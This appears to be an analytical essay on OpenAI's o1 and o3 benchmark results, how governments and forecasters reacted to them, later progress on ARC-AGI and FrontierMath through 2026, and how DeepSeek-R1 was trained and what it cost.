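Most of the improvement came with a single attempt, so repeated guessing cannot explain it. OpenAI found that accuracy rose steadily as it multiplied the compute for either training or answering.

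o1 reached the 89th percentile on Codeforces, a programming contest site where GPT-4 had done badly, while GPT-4o reached the 11th. It also answered 77% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of expert knowledge in physics, chemistry and biology, and beat the people with PhDs whom OpenAI recruited for comparison. OpenAI cautioned that this didn't make o1 more capable than someone with a PhD in all respects.

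In September 2024, customers could not use the model that got these scores. OpenAI released an early version, o1-preview, which scored 45% on the AIME with one attempt and reached the 62nd percentile on Codeforces.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet devised ARC-AGI in 2019 to test how well a system handles problems unlike any it has seen. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a simple example, the grids show green lines on a black background, and the rule is to turn the cells inside any closed loops yellow.

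In a 2024 study, LeGris and colleagues tested more than 1,700 people on ARC-AGI puzzles. Participants solved 64% of the public evaluation puzzles on average, and nearly every puzzle was solved by at least one person.

Developers can practise on several hundred public puzzles. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the benchmark, hides others so that models can't memorise the answers. It keeps one set fully private for its competitions, where programs run without internet access. It uses a "semi-private" set of 100 puzzles for commercial models, because testing these models usually means sending the puzzles to a company's servers.

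### o3's scores and what they cost

ARC Prize tested o3 on the semi-private set at two levels of compute and published the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024):

| Attempts per puzzle | Score | Time per puzzle | Cost per puzzle, as later revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 1.3 minutes | about $27 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 13.8 minutes | $4,560 |

o3's first run stayed within the $10,000 limit for ARC Prize's public leaderboard. Its second run used about 172 times as much compute and missed roughly half as many puzzles. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle, so even the cheaper run cost around five times as much as human labour.

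The costs are uncertain because OpenAI never sold this version of o3, so ARC Prize had to estimate them from the prices of other models. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the original estimate of $6,677 for the 400 public evaluation puzzles, or about $17 each. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, a more expensive model. That revision is apparently the source of the $66,772 that ARC Prize's table still shows for the same run, ten times the original estimate. At o1-pro's price, the 75.7% run would have cost about $20,000, twice the leaderboard's limit. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro, which gave the figures in the table above.

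Earlier OpenAI models had made almost no progress on these puzzles. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Chollet called o3's result a surprising "step-function increase" and wrote, "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3." He argued that a larger GPT-4 could not have matched it, and speculated that o3 succeeded by searching through possible chains of thought for one that solved a new problem. If he was right, the result supported the White House economists' claim earlier that year that the speed of progress would depend mostly on innovations.

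Other comparisons make the jump look smaller. Years before o3, programs that tried many possible rules had solved up to half the puzzles. A combination of many low-compute entries to ARC Prize's competition had reached 81% on the private set. Those programs were specialised for ARC-AGI, though, while o3 could also write code and answer science questions.

### The test of the released model

Before ARC Prize tested this version of o3, OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public training puzzles. This was legitimate, since those puzzles are meant for training and the hidden ones are different. But ARC Prize couldn't test a version trained without them, so it couldn't tell how much they had helped.

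In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 to customers, and ARC Prize tested it again. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the model scored 41% on the same semi-private puzzles at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, apparently the easier ones, so ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model from the one tested in December, adapted for chat and other products, with less test-time compute and no direct training on ARC-AGI. Because of these other changes, the lower scores do not show how much training on ARC-AGI had contributed to the December result.

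The 53% is nevertheless the better figure for judging the pace of AI progress, because it came from a product that anyone could buy. It was still about ten times GPT-4o's score from the year before, and well above the roughly 30% where ARC Prize said models using a single chain of thought typically stopped.

### Was o3 AGI?

Chollet did not think so, even on the day of the announcement. He pointed out that o3 still failed some very easy tasks and missed about 9% of the public puzzles even with the most compute. He predicted that it might score under 30% on the next version, ARC-AGI-2, where a smart person would score over 95% without training. The released o3 scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2, but his prediction was about the December version, which used much more compute.

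By Chollet's standard, AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Testers can write a harder test whenever AI passes the old one without changing that standard, as long as ordinary people can pass the new test. This was his reply to the objection that such testers will never admit that AI has reached AGI.

### FrontierMath and o3's 25%

OpenAI also announced that o3 had scored 96.7% on the AIME and 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, according to Willison's notes from the launch. Later models had little room to improve on these scores, but much more on FrontierMath, which Epoch AI had announced a month earlier.

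More than 70 mathematicians helped create FrontierMath. Its problems are original and unpublished, and according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical one takes a researcher in the field several hours. A model can run code while it works, but it must submit an exact answer that a program can check. This makes marking quick and guessing nearly useless, but a model can still reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Epoch sorts the problems into tiers, from undergraduate to research level.

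Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said that o3 had scored over 25% on FrontierMath and that all other models scored under 2%. The benchmark's creators had not expected such a high score so soon. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a mathematician who later wrote problems for FrontierMath recalls the feeling at its launch that it would remain difficult for models for years and that they would not exceed 5%.

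Mathematicians and AI researchers soon learned that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. It had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see nearly all the solutions, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI didn't give Epoch permission to disclose its involvement until shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known OpenAI was involved, and Epoch conceded that it should have been more open with them.

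The worry was that OpenAI might have trained o3 on the problems. *Thinking Machines* (2025) reports that Epoch and OpenAI said they had a verbal agreement against this. According to The Decoder, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch could not yet vouch for it. Epoch was preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

The released o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. Most of the difference probably had innocent causes. Epoch suggested that OpenAI had used a better set-up, more test-time compute or different problems. OpenAI's result covered 180 problems and Epoch's covered 290. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article, notes that OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, though Chen had quoted the higher one.

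Epoch's result does not settle whether o3 had seen the problems, because OpenAI had access to the solutions to most of the 290. Even if OpenAI cheated, this matters less for judging the pace of AI, because models from Google and Anthropic, which had no such access, have since scored much higher than o3. The 10% is also still a large jump, like the released o3's score on ARC-AGI, since it is at least five times what any other model had scored in December.

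In June 2026, Epoch published a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of its problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Some of the errors would have caused correct solutions to be marked wrong, so o3 and earlier models may have been somewhat better at mathematics than their scores suggested.

### ARC-AGI since o3

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that in September 2025 the best FrontierMath score in Epoch's own tests was still only 24.8%, for GPT-5. It had taken the industry nine months to match, under independent testing, the score OpenAI had announced for o3. The winning entry in that year's ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 24%.

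But the cost of solving the original puzzles fell 390-fold in one year, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark. That would bring o3's $4,560 per puzzle down to about $12. Much of the drop came from running fewer attempts in parallel, so it does not mean that computing became 390 times cheaper.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in December 2026, and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. The teams had to run their programs offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87% on the public leaderboard using an open-weight Chinese model and four modest graphics processors for 12 hours. Frieder credits the score to many small improvements in design and training, none decisive on its own.

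ARC Prize changed the format of its benchmark with the third version, ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, argues that developers can increasingly train for a fixed kind of puzzle, even when the test puzzles are secret. The new version therefore consists of small games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it in few moves. People can solve all of the games. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

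Less than six months after the launch, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard set-up, a model carries only its own notes from one move to the next. A "provider adapter" also preserves its hidden reasoning. The standard set-up treats all companies' models alike, while the adapter is closer to how a developer might use the model. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. By December, according to Faisal, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led under the standard set-up with 81.2%, and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the adapter.

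ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Ordinary people may not find such tasks easy. If they don't, failing the test will be weak evidence about whether AI has met Chollet's standard for AGI.

### FrontierMath since o3

Progress on FrontierMath was just as quick. After o3, Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems meant as short research projects. Epoch thought AI might not solve some of them for decades. In May 2026, a Google system solved 23 of 48, according to *AI co-mathematician* (2026). Epoch entered the problems itself, so Google's developers never saw them, but Epoch didn't limit how much computation the system could use.

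In September, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the corrected version of Tier 4. It gave 83% for both its own previous model and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, according to Forlini's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (2026). Forlini also found that OpenAI had changed the Anthropic model's score from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83% within about a day. Differences of a few points between companies' models therefore mean little, but the rise from o3's level is far too large for such noise to explain. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that Astra soon solved the last remaining problem and that Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated.

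Epoch has moved on to problems that no human has solved. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, chose 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave five models $300 of computation for each. Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. A larger budget or a well-chosen problem can lead to much more impressive results. Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

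### A one-off or a sign of faster progress?

Later models overtook o3 on both benchmarks, often at a lower cost, so the jump was not a one-off. If o3's scores had come only from practice puzzles or a huge computing budget, later models should have struggled on new tests and under tighter budgets.

AI also mastered each version of ARC-AGI much faster than the one before. The first took about five years, from 2019 to o3. The second took 21 months, and the third less than six months if the adapter counts. These intervals exaggerate the change somewhat, because few companies paid attention to ARC-AGI before 2024 and many now work on it. Scores on every version started near zero by design, since its creators looked for tasks that current models failed, so low starting scores cannot explain why the intervals became shorter.

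The strongest evidence of faster progress comes from problems with checkable answers, which developers also use to train reasoning models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. An official who saw o3's scores in December 2024 had good reason to expect rapid gains in mathematics and programming, but much less reason to expect AI to take over an office job as quickly.

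## How the o3 results reached governments

Governments learned about OpenAI's reasoning models from expert reports, company briefings and tests by their own staff. o3 appears most clearly in the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Its 96 contributors included an advisory panel with members from 30 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD. The contributors finished writing on 5 December 2024, 15 days before OpenAI announced o3, so their chair, Yoshua Bengio, added a note about the new results before the report came out on 29 January 2025.

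### Bengio's note

Bengio wrote in a note in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) that o3 did much better than any earlier model on several of the field's hardest tests. He called its ARC-AGI score a breakthrough on a test that "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". By his own account, o3's capabilities surprised him, though he wrote this after seeing the result.

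Bengio took the scores as evidence that "the pace of advances in AI capabilities may remain high or even accelerate". He reasoned that letting a model use more computing power on a problem might overcome limits that had held back earlier models. This makes a model more expensive to run, but he noted that DeepSeek's R1 showed researchers were lowering the cost. His statement expresses a belief about pace, because it concerns the rate of progress and doesn't depend on which countries are involved. He gave no date for AGI or any other milestone.

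The rest of the report shows what the contributors expected two weeks before the announcement. They wrote that progress in the coming months and years could be "anything from slow to extremely rapid", and that experts disagreed about which was likely. When Bengio added his note, the contributors left this passage in place, with a footnote referring readers to the note. Bengio gave more weight to the faster end of the range, but by writing "may" he didn't rule out a slowdown.

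OpenAI had shared only early test results for o3, and Bengio wrote that there was no public information about how the model would perform on real work. (The version OpenAI released in April scored much lower on ARC-AGI.) He thought the results underlined what the report calls the "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act on limited evidence, their measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for better evidence, it may be too late to prepare. Bengio wrote that they would often have to weigh benefits and risks before much evidence existed. He called research into o3's implications for safety and security urgent, but he didn't tell policymakers to act early.

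The note is evidence of Bengio's own beliefs. The advisory panel included officials, some from the European AI Office and the US Commerce Department, but he didn't write that they shared his surprise. The British and French technology ministers, Peter Kyle and Clara Chappaz, did not mention o3 in their joint foreword, a few pages before his note. They wrote that AI's capabilities had "continued to grow" and that experts still disagreed about its trajectory.

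### The updates of 2025 and the 2026 report

By October 2025, Bengio had concluded that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", and he gave this as the reason for the first Key Update, a shorter report between the annual editions (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*). Publishing more often takes money and staff time, so the decision is better evidence of that belief than a remark in a speech would be.

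Bengio and his co-writers attributed most of the recent progress to training models to reason step by step and giving them more computing power to answer, rather than to building larger models. In 2023, British officials had based their forecast of rapid progress on the growth of training runs. Reasoning models gave experts a second reason to expect it, one that didn't depend on ever larger training runs. The update gives these examples of progress:

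| Measure | Earlier result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions in over 100 fields | under 5% (early 2024) | 26% (August) |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | about 40% (late 2024) | over 60% |
| Length of software task that models complete half the time | 18 minutes (a year earlier) | over 2 hours |

An increase from 18 minutes to two hours in a year is 2.7 doublings, or one every 4.4 months. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) gives figures of 40 minutes in January and over two hours in August, which imply almost the same rate. METR had earlier estimated one doubling every seven months, so progress on this measure had accelerated, as Bengio's note had suggested it might.

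But the update also reports that models still had low success rates on realistic workplace tasks, and that reasoning models' scores in one study fell by as much as 65% when researchers rephrased the questions.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl also described how quickly people had got used to reasoning models. In January these had been a recent development with uncertain implications, and by October they were "background infrastructure". Bengio and his colleagues thought this made it harder to judge how fast AI was improving. This familiarity may also explain why later official texts do not mention o3, since officials could take its abilities for granted.

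A second update, in November 2025, was mostly about safeguards and risk management (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). The contributors narrowed the next full edition, published in February 2026, to risks at the frontier of AI's abilities. Bengio had been reacting to a single result a year earlier, but in the 2026 foreword he wrote that the ongoing pace of progress "raises daunting challenges" (Bengio, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

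### The American and British tests of o1

Government testers were much less impressed by o1, the model before o3. The US and UK AI safety institutes tested it before its release on hacking, biology, and software and AI development, with help from the National Security Agency and other US bodies. They published their findings on 18 December 2024, two days before the o3 announcement. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 was largely "on par with the reference models", apart from some extra ability in cryptography. Those models were GPT-4o, o1-preview and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

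| Test | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges, ten attempts at each (US) | 45% | 35% |
| Improving machine-learning models, average score (US) | 48% | 49% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 57% | 58% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 50% | 67% |

The o1 model solved 18 of the 40 hacking challenges (45%), four more than the next best model. On a set of beginners' hacking tasks, the summary lists scores of 36% for o1 and 46% for the best reference model, but the full report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) lists 46% for both.

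These results look very different from OpenAI's own, in which o1 was far ahead of GPT-4o. The difference is probably mainly because the institutes tested other skills. Many of their tests required o1 to use software tools over a series of steps, and the early version they received had trouble with this. The institutes also had limited time and spent far less on running the models than a person would have been paid for the same work, so they warned that their results might understate what the models could do. One of the reference models, o1-preview, had also had reasoning training, so o1 could be "on par" with them even if that training had helped.

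Still, an official who relied on these tests in mid-December would have had little reason to expect faster progress. The institutes had mostly tested skills that could make a model dangerous, and the largest gains from reasoning training were in mathematics.

### OpenAI's briefings in Washington

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a reasoning system code-named Strawberry to American national security officials, according to The Information's *OpenAI Shows 'Strawberry' AI to the Feds and Uses It to Develop 'Orion'*. The report relies on one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the meetings. If it is right, those officials had less reason than most people to be surprised when OpenAI released the system as o1 in September.

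In January 2025, there were rumours of a much bigger advance. Axios' *Coming soon* (2025) reported on 19 January that Sam Altman would give US officials a closed-door briefing on 30 January. Its sources in the government and at leading AI companies said the companies had been "exceeding projections" in recent months. This suggests that some American officials thought AI was advancing faster than expected. But the sources are anonymous, and the report doesn't specify which claims came from officials and which from company staff, or whose projections had been exceeded. The next day, Altman wrote that OpenAI had not built AGI and told people to "cut your expectations 100x" (quoted in BGR's *Sam Altman denies AGI release as reports swirl about US government meetings*, 2025).

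Altman did come to Washington on the 30th, along with OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil (Axios, *Altman gives AI show-and-tell to D.C. power players*, 2025). A Politico newsletter, *Sam Altman's changing pitch to Washington* (2025), lists Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, Senator Mike Rounds and the White House technology adviser Lynne Parker among the guests. Its reporter also attended, so either the briefing was less private than planned or there was a separate one.

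The guests saw a new product, Deep Research, which searches the internet and writes reports. Weil said it could do work that might take a person "anywhere from 30 minutes to 30 days" (Deccan Herald, *OpenAI unveils AI tool that can do research online*, reprinted from the New York Times). He asked it for a report on Albert Einstein that an imaginary Senate aide could use to prepare for a hearing on Einstein's nomination as energy secretary (Human Progress, *OpenAI unveils AI tool that can do research online*). Deep Research ran on a version of o3 (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Unveils AI Research Tool After DeepSeek Disruption*), so officials were watching o3 do something close to their own staff's work. That may have meant more to them than a score on visual puzzles.

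R1 had just caused a sharp fall in American technology shares, and the guests asked how it affected OpenAI's need for computing power. Altman answered that the United States needed expensive computing infrastructure to stay ahead, and that "democratic values" had to win the AI race. According to the newsletter, nobody challenged him on the spot. One guest, the economist Oren Cass, later called the demonstration "wholly unimpressive" because other companies seemed to have shown the same thing already. The event gave officials some evidence of how fast AI was advancing, but much of the reported discussion was about the American lead.

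Briefings like this continued into July 2026, when Altman returned to brief officials on OpenAI's latest model. At the time, the administration was finishing rules for voluntary government reviews of such models (Semafor, *OpenAI's Altman returns to DC ahead of crucial deadline*).

### British ministers and the Paris summit

Kyle published Britain's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* on 13 January 2025, just over three weeks after the o3 announcement. Kyle (2025) told Parliament that he had commissioned it in July 2024, so neither o1 nor o3 can explain why the government wanted a plan. In its foreword, he warned that Britain "risks falling behind" the advances made in the United States and China. His concern was Britain's own standing, not the gap between those two countries.

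In the UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), the prime minister, Keir Starmer, wrote that AI was already here and "not a technology that is coming". He also called it "the defining opportunity of our generation", and Kyle and Chappaz used the same words in the international report two weeks later. Politicians who repeat a phrase like this are probably following an agreed message, so their texts are poor evidence of reactions to a new result.

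The international report was supposed to inform the Paris summit in February. Ursula von der Leyen repeated other people's one-year forecast there but did not mention o3. US Vice President JD Vance said in his speech that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and warned that too much regulation could kill an industry "just as it's taking off" (Platformer, *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*). This doesn't show that he thought the models were improving faster, because an industry can also take off when customers find a use for its products.

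The o3 results may have influenced von der Leyen's forecast of May 2025 through Bengio, who had been surprised by o3 and had linked it to faster progress. When the European Commission had to justify the forecast, it named him among others. But it answered months after the speech, and it may have had a different statement of his in mind.

### California's report

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for expert advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill to impose safety rules on developers of the largest models. The request led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025). Its section on what had changed since the veto begins with reasoning models.

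Bommasani and colleagues wrote that AI's capabilities had "rapidly improved" in those months, and cited the benchmark results of o1, o3 and R1 as examples of what models could achieve by using more computing power when answering. They treated R1, like the two American models, as evidence of how fast AI was improving, and did not mention China in this passage.

Bommasani and colleagues also cited o3 as evidence that AI was becoming more dangerous. In one study, it had outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and OpenAI had warned in April that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In the final version of their report, they wrote that the evidence of such risks, and of a possible loss of control over AI, had grown since they published a draft in March.

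They did not turn any of this into a forecast. They repeated the international report's finding that experts disagreed about whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, and added that experts also disagreed about when AGI might arrive. But they did advise lawmakers to make it easy to revise the thresholds that determine which developers a law covers, given the pace of change.

Newsom requested the report, but independent scholars wrote it and did not argue for or against any bill. Like Bengio's note, the report shows how outside experts presented o3 to a government.

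### Specialists and politicians

In these texts, only specialists cited o3 as evidence. Bengio and the Californian scholars named it and drew conclusions about the pace of AI progress, while Kyle, Chappaz and von der Leyen did not mention it. This fits the view that o3 changed what specialists expected but made little difference to politicians.

However, a politician's failure to mention o3 is weak evidence that it didn't change their mind, because politicians rarely name a particular model in a foreword or speech. Suppose a minister whose expectations had changed because of o3 would mention it in a given text 10% of the time, and any other minister 2% of the time. The likelihood ratio for not mentioning it is then 0.90 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.92. If a reader started with a 20% estimate that o3 had changed the minister's mind, one text that didn't mention o3 would lower the estimate to about 19%.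 Ten such texts would lower it to about 10% if each were independent evidence, but the shared phrase about a "defining opportunity" suggests that official texts often aren't independent.

The specialists also reacted differently from one another. Those who worked for governments, at the two safety institutes, reported that o1 was mostly no better than other recent models. They may have changed their minds when they saw o3, but their o1 report came out too early to show it. The strongest statements about o3 came from academics who advised governments. So there is good evidence that experts discussed o3 in their advice to governments, but much less evidence that it changed officials' own expectations.

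### How forecasters changed their minds in 2025

The excitement did not last, even among specialists. 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers organisation with a podcast about AI, reports that many people expected AGI sooner after o1 and o3, then moved their dates back in the second half of 2025. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the predicted date for AGI moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 about a year later, so the expected wait grew from about six and a half years to almost eight.

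80,000 Hours gives two main technical reasons. The first is that training models on mathematics and programming mostly didn't improve them at messier tasks, such as organising an event, although people had hoped it would. A senior employee of one AI company said this had made him expect AGI later than before, because it ruled out one way progress might have been very fast.

The second reason is the amount of computing power that reasoning models need. More than two-thirds of their improvement seems to have come from giving them longer to think. Developers could increase thinking time from almost nothing to a minute, but there were not enough chips to increase it from one minute to 100 for everyday use. Training models to reason also took a lot of computing power. A model may write hundreds of pages while attempting a problem, and the only feedback it then gets is whether its final answer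 was right. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that, for the same amount of computing power, this kind of training might be only a millionth as efficient as training a model to predict text.

The shift to later forecasts for AGI is compatible with the rapid progress that Bengio and colleagues reported in October. AGI requires both the ability to solve checkable problems, where scores can rise quickly, and the hardest remaining skills, which can still improve slowly. But this shift complicates any claim about how o3 changed officials' expectations. A minister who ignored o3 in January 2025 could have looked prudent by December, and an adviser who forecast an earlier date because of o3 might have returned to a later one before the next annual strategy.

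Expectations changed again in early 2026, when many experts suddenly began predicting that AI would soon improve itself very quickly. Later models also scored higher on ARC-AGI and FrontierMath, contrary to the worry that reasoning models had delivered only a one-time gain.

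## What DeepSeek-R1 showed about cost, method and speed

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a month after OpenAI announced o3. DeepSeek published the model's parameters and a paper on how it had trained them, so outsiders could study R1 far more closely than o1 or o3. A peer-reviewed version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2025 and included figures for the cost of training R1.

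### How DeepSeek built R1

R1 is based on V3, a language model DeepSeek released in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, saves a lot of computation by sending each token through only a few of the model's specialised parts.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe how they first made an experimental model called R1-Zero. Developers usually show a model worked examples before starting reinforcement learning, but the team skipped this step because they suspected that human examples might keep the model from finding better ways to reason. They started reinforcement learning directly on the base version of V3 and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format.

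Training took 10,400 steps, with 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million answers in all. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, the school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. R1-Zero also drew on what V3 had already learned. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), says that V3's training data contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek said it had not included those answers on purpose.

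R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, the team went back to the base version of V3, trained it on a few thousand readable examples, and then applied reinforcement learning. They used the resulting model to help produce about 800,000 new examples, trained the base model on those, and finished with more reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

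DeepSeek then trained six smaller open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families on the same 800,000 examples. In this process, called distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a stronger model's answers without going through reinforcement learning itself.

### Scoring answers against each other

DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method, group relative policy optimization, compares several answers to the same question. Each answer gets an "advantage":

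advantage = (answer's reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes four answers and gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. If only one is correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer's advantage is (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or 1.73.

| Correct answers out of four | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
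|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A rare success on a hard question therefore affects the model more than a routine success on an easy one. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them. The full formula also limits how much one step can change the model and penalises large departures from an earlier version.

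An older method, PPO, needs a second model, usually about as large as the one being trained, to predict rewards. DeepSeek's method instead uses the average reward for a group of answers to the same question. In a test on mathematics problems, a carefully tuned version of PPO did almost as well, so the main benefit was lower cost.

### R1's scores beside o1's

| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 (December 2024) |
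|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500, mathematics problems | 90.2% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond, expert science questions | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces, percentile among human contestants | 58.7 | 96.3 | 96.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot, code editing | 49.6% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA, little-known facts | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

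R1 was about as good as o1 at mathematics and contest programming, but clearly worse at recalling facts and editing code. It improved on V3 much less in software engineering than in mathematics. The team said this was because software tests ran too slowly for large-scale reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China, so the two companies may have run the tests differently. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, complained that DeepSeek left out benchmarks on which R1 did not lead. But Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* points out that o1 was ahead on six of the 11 measures for which DeepSeek gave both scores. R1 also did well on Chatbot Arena, an independent comparison in which users vote between two anonymous answers. On 24 January, it shared first place there with o1 and a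 Google model, after an adjustment for writing style.

### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek calculated its training costs by multiplying the hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules so it could sell them in China.

| Training stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: learning to predict text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
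| V3: learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: further training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Added for R1** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The $5.6 million was the cost of V3's final training, and DeepSeek stated that it excluded earlier research and test runs. It also excludes salaries. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that the $294,000, which DeepSeek disclosed only with the *Nature* paper, is in addition to V3's cost. The $294,000 figure doesn't include the team's preparatory experiments with a smaller model on older chips.

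Outside calculations suggest that DeepSeek did not understate V3's cost, although some people suspected it had. Epoch AI estimated that training V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, based on the model's design and the amount of training data. DeepSeek's chips could have done this in the reported time at 23% of their maximum speed, so Epoch AI thought the reported cost was, if anything, high. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. Both calculations rely on DeepSeek's own figure for the amount of training data, which outsiders can't check.

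DeepSeek's total spending was far higher. Patel and colleagues estimated that the company and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, had access to about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips. They put the cost of servers at about $1.6 billion and of running them at $944 million. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, used the same reported number of chips, put their price at about $1 billion, and concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American AI companies. The two estimates aren't independent, since Amodei took the chip count from Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis.

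Many people compared the $6 million cost of one DeepSeek training run with the entire budgets of American companies, which were spending billions. A closer comparison is Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Amodei wrote had cost "a few $10M's" to train. V3 was perhaps five or ten times cheaper.

### What R1 implied about US–China standing

R1 was good evidence that China was closer behind the United States than many Americans had thought. It matched o1 four months after OpenAI first announced that model, and about five weeks after the version that DeepSeek compared it with. Evidence that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission collected in 2024 had suggested a lag of at least a year. Officials who had relied on that evidence should have reduced their estimate considerably.

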